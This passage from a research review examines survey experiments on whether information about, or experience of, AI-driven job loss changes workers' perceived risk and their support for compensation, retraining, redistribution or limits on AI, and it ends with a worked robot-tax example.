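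Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than the earlier dates. Their experiment didn't test the credibility of the forecasts, and there is some evidence against the idea. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes an earlier pilot survey in which Americans gave a median 44% chance that such AI would exist by 2027, and 62% by 2037. Plenty of people therefore thought an early date was plausible well before this experiment. The 2026 forecast may also have failed to worry some participants because it wasn't new to them.

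Chance is another possible explanation. Even if none of the forecasts had any effect, three comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result up to about 14% of the time. The effects of the 2060 and 2026 forecasts also may not differ, even though only the first was significant. With about 610 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 standard deviations or more.

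A fourth possibility is that people believed the forecast and still felt safe. AI that can do a nurse's or a clerk's work may arrive years before hospitals and insurers reorganise to use it. UC Merced reports that participants who read about AI's rapid development thought automation might come somewhat sooner, but their economic outlook barely changed.

If credibility was the obstacle, though, a forecast of imminent job loss should worry people more today than in March 2024, because AI is now far more capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 2026) puts public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks, most of them in software. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, a year after Menon and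 Zhang's fieldwork.

Workers also seem to take near-term job loss more seriously than they did in 2022. The average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026). Golin and Rauh found a figure of 35% over ten years in 2022, which would be only about 8% over two years if the risk were the same every year. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and people are bad at adjusting their answers to the time period. Still, it suggests that the 2024 result is a poor guide to how people would react to the same forecasts now.

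### Why the studies disagree

Telling workers that their jobs are at risk may have little effect on the policies they support, either because it barely changes their perceived risk or because perceived risk barely affects what they want. In a hypothetical example, two groups of workers put their risk at 20% and then read that it is 50%. One group might barely raise its estimate, while the other might raise it substantially but still want much the same policies.

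| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the new number and their own estimate | 30 points | 30 points |
| Share of the gap they close | 10% | 100% |
| Change in perceived risk | 3 points | 30 points |
| Change in support for higher benefits per point of perceived risk | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| Total change in support | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

An experiment that measures only policy views can't distinguish these groups, and with 1,000 people in each arm it would probably find no effect in either case. But if layoffs at nearby firms later convinced both groups that their risk was 50%, support for higher benefits would be 15 points above its starting level in group A and only 1.5 points above it in group B.

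Golin and Rauh's results don't settle how much of the correlation between perceived risk and support for redistribution is causal, because they analyse how far the new number differed from people's estimates, not how far people then changed those estimates. Among otherwise similar people, those who were certain of losing their jobs scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on the redistribution index than those who saw no risk. In the experiment, the effect was 0.22 standard deviations for a 100-point difference between the new number and a person's estimate. If people moved their estimates only a quarter of the way to the new number, the effect of perceived risk itself would be 0.22 / 0.25 = 0.88, and the whole correlation could be causal. If they believed the new number completely, only about a quarter of the correlation would be causal. Some of it is probably not causal in any case, since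 people who tend to give high answers to percentage questions would report both a high risk and a high preferred tax.

Several of the other studies barely changed how people saw the threat to jobs. Ladreit's news story didn't change people's views of their own jobs, so it barely tested whether those views matter. Menon and Zhang's participants hardly revised their expectations about when job losses would come. Arntz and colleagues did lower concern about unemployment, but by too little to reliably detect even a fairly strong link between concern and demand for policy. If a fall of one standard deviation in concern reduced demand for policy by 0.3, a fall of 0.15 would reduce it by 0.045. An experiment with groups of about 1,290 can reliably detect only differences of 0.11 or more.

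The studies also differ in whether good and bad news cancel out. Golin and Rauh's participants read numbers that were, on average, only 2.4 points above their own estimates. At 0.22 standard deviations per 100 points, that implies an average shift of 0.005 standard deviations, too small for a survey of this size to detect. Golin and Rauh found an effect because they had recorded each person's estimate beforehand and could separate those who got bad news from those who got good news. A study that compared only group averages could have missed it.

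Zhang's experiments are the hardest to explain this way, because people changed their beliefs and still wanted the same policies. However, they corrected their beliefs about the threat to American jobs, which may have little to do with how safe they feel their own jobs are.

Together, the experiments suggest that general information about automation does little to increase demand for compensation, but that information about a person's own occupation can increase it somewhat. They provide much less evidence about how workers would respond if they were firmly convinced that they would lose their jobs, because no treatment clearly convinced them of this. Some researchers have therefore started showing workers an AI system doing their own tasks.

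### Trials registered in 2026

Two newer experiments should help to separate the two steps. Neither had published results by early December 2026.

Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to survey 1,500 people in June 2026. Each participant watches one of three educational videos, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated idea in economics. Some also see the phrase "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions that follow, which tests the effect of bringing AI to mind separately from the effect of the videos. Bottan and Preuss measure expectations for the economy and for the participant's own life separately, to see whether a video that changes the first also changes the second. They also record whether people opt in to upskilling, which is better evidence than a stated intention to retrain.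 Near the end, half of the participants read that AI may increase the returns to owning businesses, software and data centres, just before they answer questions about taxing capital. The main limitation is the sample size, because with about 500 people per video, the trial could miss effects smaller than about 0.18 standard deviations. Golin and Rauh's estimates imply an effect well below that for a typical worker.

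The Japanese trial is much larger. In *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, Okubo and Wagner (2026) added an experiment to a long-running national panel. They expect about 9,000 people to take part between late August and the end of November 2026. Everyone estimates how many of every 100 workers in Japan are in jobs with high AI exposure, and a random half then see a published estimate of the true share. All participants give their policy views and afterwards estimate the share again, so Okubo and Wagner can measure changes in beliefs as well as policy views. They expect to be able to detect an effect on policy views of about 0.06 standard deviations. They will repeat the questions in early 2027, without showing the information again, to see whether any change lasts.

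If beliefs in Japan change a lot and policy views don't, that will be good evidence that the two are weakly linked, but only for beliefs about the country as a whole. A worker can learn that many jobs are highly exposed without concluding that hers is one of them, or that exposure means dismissal. The trial could also miss an increase in demand for social insurance, because its main outcome is support for reducing income differences between rich and poor, not support for unemployment benefits. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, tests the personal threat more directly. It uses a survey experiment to correct people's beliefs about the automation risk of their own jobs and measures the effects on their economic anxiety and policy support.

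## Using AI, or watching it do one's work

A claims clerk who reads a forecast learns only that her job is at risk. If she uses a chatbot to draft decisions on claims, she learns how much of the work it can do, but also how much it speeds her up and where it goes wrong. These lessons may cancel out, leaving her perceived risk of losing her job unchanged. Suppose she saw a 40% chance that AI would become able to do her job and a 50% chance that her employer would then replace her, for a perceived risk of 20%. After a week with the chatbot, she might raise the first figure to 60% but lower the second to a third, because using the tool seems to require someone who understands claims, and her perceived risk would still be 20%.

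Direct experience could therefore increase people's worry, reduce it or leave it unchanged. In the experiments so far, people who used a chatbot became more positive about AI, while people who watched AI do their own work seem to have become more supportive of taxing and regulating it.

### Working with ChatGPT

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had 1,041 working-age British adults do three office tasks in July 2023. Participants improved a rude, error-filled email about a workplace dispute. They then judged the persuasiveness of two texts of about 500 words, one for and one against a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The best tenth of each group earned a bonus, so participants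 had some reason to try.

Haslberger and colleagues preregistered predictions that ChatGPT users would fear more for their jobs, think worse of AI and want more social protection.

| Question | Control group | Difference among ChatGPT users | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, software or a robot is likely to replace my job within five years | 19% | −3 points | −7 to +2 |
| I am likely to lose my job because my technological skills aren't good enough | 9% | 0 points | −3 to +4 |
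| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +9 points | +3 to +15 |
| AI is a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10 points | −16 to −4 |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8 points | −14 to −2 |
| Government should ensure training for all who want it (five-point scale) | 4.13 | +0.21 | +0.09 to +0.33 |
| Government should ensure a job for everyone who wants one (five-point scale) | 3.82 | +0.14 | −0.01 to +0.29 |
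| Government should ensure a reasonable living standard for the unemployed (five-point scale) | 4.03 | +0.13 | −0.01 to +0.27 |

The first two predictions failed. ChatGPT users were no more afraid for their jobs, and they thought better of AI. The vast majority rated the tool useful or very useful, so disappointment with it doesn't explain these results. The third prediction had more support, but only the result for training is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is surprisingly large for a survey that took most people about half an hour. The other two policy effects are about half that size.

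### Concern for others, or something else?

The insurance account, in which people want protection because they feel at risk, can't easily explain why support rose when perceived risk didn't. Haslberger and colleagues suggest the motive was sociotropic, meaning people were thinking about society as a whole and not just themselves. People who try ChatGPT may conclude that they will benefit from AI but others won't, and want the state to help those who don't.

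This is plausible, but it was not one of the registered predictions, and participants weren't asked what they expected to happen to other workers. The closest thing to a test was a final question about what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market, and the answers count slightly against it. If ChatGPT users had become more concerned about displaced workers, they should have written more about job losses, retraining and income support. Their answers had about 4% less on this theme, as measured by a statistical model that sorts text into topics, and slightly more on AI's limitations.

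The insurance account also does better within subgroups than it does on average:

| Group | Change in fear of losing the job through weak technological skills | Change in fear of replacement by AI, software or a robot | Change in support for the unemployed (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +2 points | −2 points | +0.28 |
| Women | −6 points | −5 points | −0.29 |
| No degree | +9 points | −7 points | +0.30 |
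| Degree | −3 points | −2 points | +0.06 |

After using ChatGPT, people without a degree were more afraid that their skills would prove inadequate, and they wanted more support for the unemployed. Women became less afraid of this and wanted less support. This roughly fits the idea that people want benefits as insurance. But the pattern appears in only one of the two questions about fear. In the other, fear of being replaced by the technology itself fell in every group, by amounts that could be due to chance. The subgroups are also small, with only about 210 people who had no degree.

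Haslberger and colleagues acknowledge that overall support for the unemployed rose because about two thirds of participants were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the average change would have been about zero.

The increase in support for training is more solid, but self-interest, rather than concern for others, could explain it. The question was about training for everyone who wants to upgrade their skills, and people who have just found ChatGPT useful may want a course in it themselves.

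The tasks may also have influenced the policy answers. Shortly before answering questions about social policy, everyone read arguments for and against basic income, but people in the ChatGPT group could also read the chatbot's assessment of those arguments. If that assessment was sympathetic to basic income, it could have raised support for government help for reasons unrelated to jobs.

ChatGPT users also placed themselves 0.33 points further left on an ideology scale from 0 to 10, which is odd because people's ideology is usually stable. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people called themselves more left-wing to be consistent with the policy answers they had just given. The ChatGPT group may instead have happened to be slightly further left from the start, which would have raised its support for all three policies. Haslberger and colleagues checked whether the two groups were similar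 in characteristics such as age, sex, education and income, but did not check their earlier political views.

In the *Journal of European Public Policy* version of *Rage against the machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) narrow their policy claim to "activating" social policy, meaning help with finding or keeping work, such as training. The data support this much better than the broader claim about progressive social policy.

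The experiment provides little evidence on whether perceived risk makes people want transfers, because it didn't raise perceived risk on average. It is more informative about the second premise of the compensation argument, that threatened workers perceive the threat. People can use AI for ordinary office tasks, find it very useful and still feel as safe in their jobs as before.

### Watching AI do one's own job

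Many participants did similar tasks at work, but the tasks weren't specific to anyone's occupation. In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished manuscript from 2025, Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig made the threat more personal by showing workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. A claims clerk, for example, might watch a model assess a claim. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, apparently raising it, but not support for classic redistribution. They don't report how large the effects were.

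In the British experiment, by contrast, support for government limits on AI fell. One likely reason is that the British participants chose what to ask ChatGPT and what to do with its answers, so they saw a tool that helped them. The workers in the video experiment watched a machine do a central part of their job without them. The experiments also used different participants and policy questions, so this explanation is far from certain.

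The video experiment most closely matches the threat in the compensation argument, but its result fits poorly with the third premise. Workers who saw AI do their core task apparently wanted to restrict the technology rather than move income from rich to poor, though they may still have wanted higher unemployment benefits. Support for an automation tax is also ambiguous, because the tax could slow automation, pay for compensation, or both.

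Managers respond similarly to evidence of displacement. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed 2,000 American and British managers videos summarising evidence on AI's productivity benefits, videos on its potential to displace workers, or unrelated videos. Those who saw the evidence on displacement planned to adopt less AI. Firms could therefore restrict some use of AI themselves, without any new law.

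### Chatting with AI compared with a video about it

The master's thesis *AI and the Future of Politics* (Manschein, 2023) tested both kinds of exposure in one experiment. In May and June 2023, 199 Germans of working age chatted freely with a GPT-3.5 chatbot for three minutes. Another 226 watched a neutral two-minute video about how such models could change the work of teachers, lawyers, journalists, authors and programmers. A control group of 327 did neither.

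Manschein expected exposure to AI to make people fear for their social status, which would make them more populist and less willing to share. In the control group, 52% agreed that the will of the people should be the most important principle in politics, compared with 64% of those who chatted and 62% of those who watched the video. The other two measures of populism, rejecting challenges to tradition and wanting a strong leader who is above the law, did not change significantly. The higher agreement on the first measure is weak evidence of a turn to populism, since many people who would never vote for a populist party also think that the will of the people should come first.

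Support for reducing the gap between rich and poor was 5 points higher among those who chatted and 3 points higher among those who watched the video, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because the groups were small, the margin of error on the first figure is about 9 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 14. The experiment gives no evidence that contact with AI makes people oppose redistribution, but it can't rule out a fairly large increase in support.

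The uneven group sizes are another concern. Manschein removed people who deliberately did not answer some of the open questions, and he asked one of those questions, about feelings towards AI, only to people who had chatted or watched the video. This may have removed more uncooperative people from these groups than from the control group. If such people are less likely to agree with statements in surveys, their removal could explain part of the rise in populist answers.

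Chatting and watching had similar effects here, but Haslberger's chatbot users and Anelli's viewers appear to have shifted their views on restriction in opposite directions. Manschein's video covered five occupations, and most viewers presumably worked in none of them. Seeing AI do one's own job may matter more than whether one uses it or watches it.

### From the chatbots of 2023 to the agents of 2026

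The British participants had more reason to feel safe in July 2023 than they would now, because they were early adopters of ChatGPT. When the polling company YouGov recruited participants that spring, only 16% of the 34,211 people it asked had their own account. They could reasonably expect to benefit from being ahead of their colleagues, but that advantage shrinks as everyone else starts using AI.

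They also saw a much weaker technology than today's. In their written answers, they most often discussed what AI could not do, and several argued that it was a useful aid but no substitute for a worker. ChatGPT could then fix an email if someone pasted it in and checked the result. An AI agent can now complete a whole assignment, at least in software, which shows workers far more directly whether it can do the work without them. For many workers, using an agent may feel more like watching one of Anelli's videos than like using ChatGPT did in 2023. If so, more experience with AI, which reduced support for restriction in 2023, could now increase it.

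Watching AI do one's work might not raise perceived risk, because a clerk who supervises several AI agents might feel more valuable than before. In the 2026 survey of American workers' fears of losing their jobs to generative AI, perceived risk was about the same whether or not people used AI at work. Experience with AI may therefore have little overall effect on perceived risk, even in 2026. But people who use AI at work have different jobs from those who don't, so the comparison can't show what would happen if the others started using it.

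The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) also warns that perceived risk may rise as firms use AI more widely and it becomes clearer who wins and who loses. The insurance motive could then matter more than it did in 2023.

Haslberger's *How do people reason about social protection in the age of AI?* describes a larger experiment that should help test this, with 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Participants do a task, then watch a demonstration of AI as either a coworker or a competitor. They also see either an optimistic or a pessimistic expert forecast, so for some the forecast contradicts the demonstration. If half of each national sample sees each version, the experiment could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.1 standard deviations within a country, about half the size of the training effect in Britain.

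Haslberger suggests that experience may matter more for support for compensation, and expert forecasts more for support for policies that steer the technology. Anelli's results seem to suggest the opposite, since a demonstration changed views on restriction but not on redistribution. If people who see AI as a competitor also feel less secure and want higher unemployment benefits, that would be good evidence for the insurance account. If they want higher benefits without feeling less secure, concern for others would become a more convincing explanation.

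## Fairness, blame of employers, and political messages about AI

People can believe that AI will eliminate jobs without thinking anyone has done wrong. Suppose an insurer replaces 200 claims clerks with AI. A newspaper could present this as progress that makes insurance cheaper, as bad luck for people who trained for the wrong job, or as a decision by managers to raise profits at workers' expense. The clerks lose the same income in every version, but readers may draw different conclusions about who should pay. Bad luck is a reason for public insurance against job loss, as it is for illness. If readers blame the managers, they may want the insurer to pay, through severance or a tax on firms that automate.

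*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that job loss from AI depends mainly on laws, corporate strategies and political decisions, and that companies selling AI benefit when people see it as a force of nature.

Views about fairness could raise support for transfers even among workers who don't fear for their own jobs, because they can still think that others have suffered an injustice. If, for example, a fifth of workers felt threatened and fear raised their support for higher benefits by 10 points, support across the workforce would rise by 2 points. A sense of injustice that raised everyone's support by 4 points would add twice as much. Trade may offer a precedent. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, cite the economist Dani Rodrik's argument that people turn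 against trade because it seems unfair, not because it increases inequality.

### Rhetoric and past job loss

In a British survey experiment reported in Jeffrey's *Automation and the Future of Work* (2021), some participants read about an automation shock in politicised language, while a control group read nothing about automation or job loss. According to Magistro and colleagues, the politicised text made people more likely to think that a rise in inequality caused by automation would be unfair, and this belief increased their support for redistribution. They also list the experiment among those in which simulated automation shocks didn't raise support for redistribution. Both statements can be true if plain news of job losses had no effect but the rhetoric did.

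This is the most direct evidence that a sense of unfairness can raise support for redistribution, which fear alone doesn't do. But Jeffrey randomised which text participants read, not whether they believed the inequality was unfair. The rhetoric may have raised support in some other way, for example by reminding left-wing participants of what their side usually wants, and they may then have called the inequality unfair to be consistent.

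In an American survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, Jeffrey and Matakos (2024), in *Automation Anxiety, Fairness Perceptions, and Redistribution*, studied whether people's past experiences affect how they respond to information about automation's effect on inequality. Ladreit, who describes a 2021 draft of the paper, reports that the information barely changed support for redistribution overall, but seemed to raise it among people who had lost their jobs or been suspended from work because of the pandemic.

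One explanation is that these people had just learned how easily a worker can lose a job through no fault of her own, so they saw future losses as undeserved. But they may just have felt more at risk, in which case the motive is insurance again. The pandemic also didn't hit workers at random. If it mostly hit people in insecure, badly paid jobs, their jobs could explain the response just as well as their recent experience could.

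Ladreit found no such pattern in her experiment with the news story about layoffs. Naming machines as the cause didn't increase support for retraining or financial help among people who had ever been unemployed. If anything, people who had never been unemployed reacted more, becoming more supportive of taxing firms. Ladreit points out that unemployment years ago is less vivid than a layoff during the pandemic. Also, unlike hers, the control group in the pandemic study read about no economic shock, so the effect in that study may be a reaction to the prospect of job loss, whatever the cause.

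### Do people blame firms that automate?

The compensation argument assumes that threatened workers blame technology, but workers can blame technology for losing their jobs without blaming the firm that installed it.

Ladreit asked participants whether firms are justified in replacing people with robots if they get better work at a lower cost, or whether there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace. In the control group, 35.7% said firms were justified. The share was 4.2 points higher among people who had read that machines caused the layoffs, and they considered the job losses no more unfair than the control group did. Perhaps people who read no explanation for the layoffs imagined a worse one, such as greed or bad management, while the others saw cheaper production as a legitimate reason.

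Yet 84% of the control group thought firms should probably or definitely be responsible for helping the displaced workers, compared with just over 70% who said the same of the government. Naming machines didn't change the figure for firms, and it barely changed support for taxing and regulating them. Many people apparently accept that a firm may automate and still think it owes something to the workers it lays off. That view fits severance pay or employer-funded retraining better than general redistribution. However, the survey mentioned no costs, which makes it easy to assign responsibility to everyone.

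General views about fairness predict support for compensation. In Ladreit's control group, people who thought the gap between rich and poor was unfair were much more supportive of financial help for laid-off workers. The difference was nearly four times the difference between people who had and hadn't been unemployed. But people who thought the gap was unfair responded to the news about machines no differently from anyone else. They may have seen the layoffs as one firm's business decision, with little to do with inequality.

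### Telling people what automation costs and what they gain

Magistro and colleagues tested whether changing how fair automation seemed also changed support for policy. In March 2022 they surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing a new computer-based technology.

A sixth of participants read only about the downsides, including an employee's warning that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower wages. Another sixth read a vague account of the trade-offs, in which production costs would fall, prices might fall, and the firm would gain some jobs and lose others. The remaining two thirds saw four tables with specific, randomly varied numbers for prices, jobs and wages.

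Participants then rated their agreement that the firm's decision was fair on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.23 among those who read only about costs, 3.37 among those who saw the tables and 3.68 among those who read the vague account. The vague account did about as well as the best combination of prices and jobs that Magistro and colleagues could estimate, which scored 3.60 and had prices halving, 150 more high-skilled workers hired and only 50 low-skilled workers cut. People evidently imagine quite generous outcomes when they aren't given numbers, which suggests that firms have little to gain from specifying who loses.

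The firm's prices affected fairness ratings most. The average rating was 3.52 when the firm halved its prices and 3.19 when it left them unchanged. A firm that leaves prices unchanged keeps the savings or spends them on its high-skilled staff, so this condition is the closest the experiment comes to presenting automation as a way to raise profits. People also thought automation was less fair when the remaining low-skilled workers took larger pay cuts, but larger raises for high-skilled workers made no difference. This evidence suggests that the insurer in the earlier example would face less anger if it passed its savings on to customers, even if just as many clerks lost their jobs.

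Magistro and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in support for any of the eight policies they asked about, including more social spending for laid-off workers, a basic income and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

Regressions from Magistro and colleagues show that this result is fairly precise. Compared with the costs-only article, the vague account raised perceived fairness by 0.45 points and changed support for social spending by −0.02 points (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06). Even if the true effect were −0.10, and all of it came from seeing automation as fairer, a one-point rise in perceived fairness would reduce support for social spending by less than a quarter of a point.

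That counts against the idea that demand for transfers rises much when people see a firm's decision as unfair. It is weaker evidence against Jeffrey's finding, which concerned whether the resulting inequality is fair. A person can think the insurer is entitled to automate but that clerks shouldn't bear all the losses from making insurance cheaper. Cheaper insurance could even strengthen the case for compensating them, because society then has more to share. Magistro and colleagues also had no control group that read nothing about automation, so they can't tell whether all three accounts raised support for these policies equally.

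### Political statements in three countries

Voters are more likely to hear about fairness from politicians than from researchers. Battiston and colleagues tested political messages on 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. A control group of 3,304 people read no statement. The others each read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician:

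- The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity, new jobs and more meaningful work, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going increasingly to "tech tycoons". It promised to protect workers and ensure "a fair and just transition".
- The balanced speech said the effects were uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

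The pessimistic speech therefore combined a threat with an accusation about who gains, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Participants then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, gave reasons, and chose as many as they liked from nine policies. They could also say they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the speeches.

| Difference from the control group, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
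|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

In the control group, 64% wanted policymakers to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention without making people think their own jobs were at greater risk. This is some evidence that political messages can work through concern for the country or for other workers. But "intervention" is vague, and people who want it may have privacy or safety in mind rather than income support.

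In Battiston and colleagues' study, the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the increase was not significant. They describe their findings as similar in all three countries, but the gap between Italy and Germany is more than two and a half times its standard error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Willingness to sign fell significantly only in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each reduced it by 5.1 points.

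Only about 3% of participants signed a petition on the website, and Battiston and colleagues couldn't match those signatures to the speeches. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

### Did support for redistribution rise?

The paper's results section reports that every speech slightly increased support for redistribution, but its discussion section says that exposure to the speeches "does not translate into more demand for redistributive policies".

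The tables support the results section. In the full sample, each of the three groups that read a speech differed significantly from the control group. Among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check, support for redistribution was 2.7 points higher after the optimistic and pessimistic speeches and 2.9 points higher after the balanced one.

The increase was the same whether the politician promised prosperity or warned of lost jobs, so the threat had no additional effect. The discussion is correct on this point but worded incorrectly. The category is also broader than its name suggests. Besides universal income, higher unemployment benefits and minimum wages, it includes lower taxes on labour, which someone who wants a smaller state could support.

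Even an optimistic speech about AI increased support for redistribution. All three speeches promised government policies, which may have put people in the mood to choose some. Another possible explanation is that the people who read speeches were more diligent survey-takers than the control group. They had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, and some dropped out at that point, while the control group had no such questions. Diligent people may tick more boxes when they can choose as many policies as they like.

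One of the paper's checks fits this explanation. When Battiston and colleagues kept only people who had made fewer than three mistakes on those questions, the increases in support for redistribution roughly doubled, to between 5.0 and 5.9 points. They suggest that the main estimates may understate the effect of political messages. But the control group had no questions to answer, so the check can only have removed people who had read a speech, which made the groups less comparable. In the reduced sample, even the optimistic speech seems to make people give more arguments against AI. That makes little sense as an effect of its message, but it is what one would expect from people who answer more carefully. Battiston and colleagues also reweighted the groups by age, gender, education, income and employment status, which left the main results intact, but those traits don't capture diligence.

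Comparing the speeches with each other avoids this problem, because all their readers faced similar questions. Demand for intervention was 9.3 points higher among readers of the pessimistic speech than among readers of the optimistic one, and support for a tax on firms that use robots was about 4 points higher, but support for redistribution was no higher. The message apparently affected support for state action on the technology but not for moving income to workers.

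### How long the effects lasted

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025. The groups no longer differed significantly in their demand for intervention or in their support for any policy.

The effects probably faded, but the follow-up was too small to show that they disappeared entirely. With about 750 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more in demand for intervention, slightly more than the original effect of the pessimistic speech. It could have missed an effect that was still a third or half of its original size.

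Lasting effects would have been surprising, though. Participants read the speeches only once, and the speeches contained predictions and promises but no facts to remember. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government followed within weeks. In a real campaign, voters would hear the same message many times, and from politicians they already trust or distrust. So the follow-up is good evidence that one speech about AI doesn't change minds for long, but weak evidence about what a party could achieve with a year of campaigning on the subject.

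### Does this explain why politicians avoided AI?

Battiston and colleagues argue that their results help explain why parties had said so little about automation and AI. In their account, parties look for issues that divide voters and mobilise their supporters, but messages about AI moved people towards the middle and made them less willing to act. Centre-left parties also had little to gain from warning about job losses if it didn't increase support for redistribution.

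The experiment only partly supports the paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", because the pessimistic speech didn't reduce willingness to sign. A politician who promised to protect workers would have gained support for intervention without measurably reducing petition signatures. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points, but this was one of many subgroups, so the result could be due to chance.

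Polarisation fell after the optimistic and balanced speeches but rose slightly after the pessimistic one. Battiston and colleagues measure it by multiplying the share of people who choose the optimistic petition by the share who choose the pessimistic one, then multiplying the result by four, so an even split between the two scores 1.

Parties can also campaign on issues that don't divide voters, such as crime, which almost everyone wants less of but parties still compete over who would reduce. Battiston and colleagues may be more convincing when they point to uncertainty, since a party that doesn't know who will lose from AI doesn't know whom to promise help. They also cite research finding that candidates' promises to protect workers worked less well when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring.

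A simpler explanation for some of the silence is that AI hadn't yet become a major issue. The evidence that parties avoided it includes Facebook posts going back to 2020 and Italian party programmes from the 2022 election, held before ChatGPT was released.

American politics has changed a great deal since then. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, June 2026) described policymakers considering ideas such as government stakes in AI companies. By October, data centres had become prominent in major midterm races, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In a poll it reports, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 thought it very or extremely important for the government to protect the country's workforce. It's no longer plausible that politicians in general see AI as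 a subject to avoid, at least in the United States. They may still avoid discussing what to do for displaced workers, a subject that remained rare in parliamentary speeches in 2026.

Some of what Battiston and colleagues found still seems to hold. In the 2026 poll, worry about AI crosses party lines, and few people think either party has an advantage on the issue, so one could still claim it. A message about unfairness could also build on what people already expect from AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a survey of more than 7,300 adults in which people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs.

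The 2024 experiment can't show what would happen if a party tried this, because its speeches came from an unnamed politician with no stated party. If Democrats promised to make AI companies pay for the jobs they eliminate and Republicans opposed it, many voters would probably side with their own party, and opinion could become more divided instead of less.

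## Compensating losers or limiting the technology

Threatened workers might prefer the government to keep machines from taking their jobs, whereas the compensation argument assumes they want money if they lose them. Watching AI do their own core task apparently made workers more supportive of an automation tax and AI regulation, but not of redistribution. If that reaction is typical, a party could win over threatened workers by restricting the technology, without offering them any transfers.

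Several studies have measured support for both compensation and restriction. Threatened people often lean towards restriction, but their answers depend a lot on which alternatives the researchers offered and who would pay.

### Policies that fit more than one category

Many policies are easy to classify as compensation, training or restriction, but new taxes on AI firms are harder to classify because their effect depends on what the government taxes and how it spends the revenue.

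| Policy | Does it slow replacement? | Does it pay people who lose their jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher unemployment benefits | No | Yes |
| Public retraining courses | No | Not directly |
| Ban on AI deciding insurance claims | Yes | No |
| Compulsory severance for workers whom AI replaces | Somewhat | Yes |
| Tax on each automated job, with the revenue going to displaced workers | Yes | Yes |
| Tax on AI companies' profits, with the revenue going to displaced workers | Probably not much | Yes |

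A robot tax that funds benefits is both restriction and compensation, and the tax rate determines the mix. A model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) helps to show how. In the model, firms automate too much because laid-off workers spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Each firm automates a share of its tasks equal to

α = (s − τ − ℓ/N) / k

Here s is what the firm saves by automating a task, τ is the tax per automated task, and ℓ is the loss of sales from automating a task, which N firms share equally. The term k determines how quickly further automation becomes more expensive.

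Suppose ten insurers each employ 1,000 claims clerks, and count each clerk's job as one task. Replacing a clerk saves $30,000 and reduces the ten firms' combined sales by $20,000, and k is $40,000.

| Tax per replaced clerk | Clerks replaced at each insurer | Revenue from each insurer |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 700 | $0 |
| $14,000 | 350 | $4.9 million |
| $18,000 | 250 | $4.5 million |
| $28,000 | 0 | $0 |

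The paper's optimal tax rate here is $18,000, which charges each insurer for the nine tenths of the lost sales that fall on its rivals. Above $14,000, each increase protects more jobs but raises less money. At $28,000 the tax only limits the technology and raises no money, so it could not fund benefits that a government had promised to pay from it.

The paper suggests that the best use of the revenue is probably income support for displaced workers in the short run and retraining in the longer run. Both would help these workers spend again, which would reduce the lost sales that justified the tax. So in this model, better compensation reduces the need to limit the technology.

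A tax on AI companies' profits makes it more expensive for an insurer to replace a clerk with AI only if the AI companies pass the tax on in their prices.

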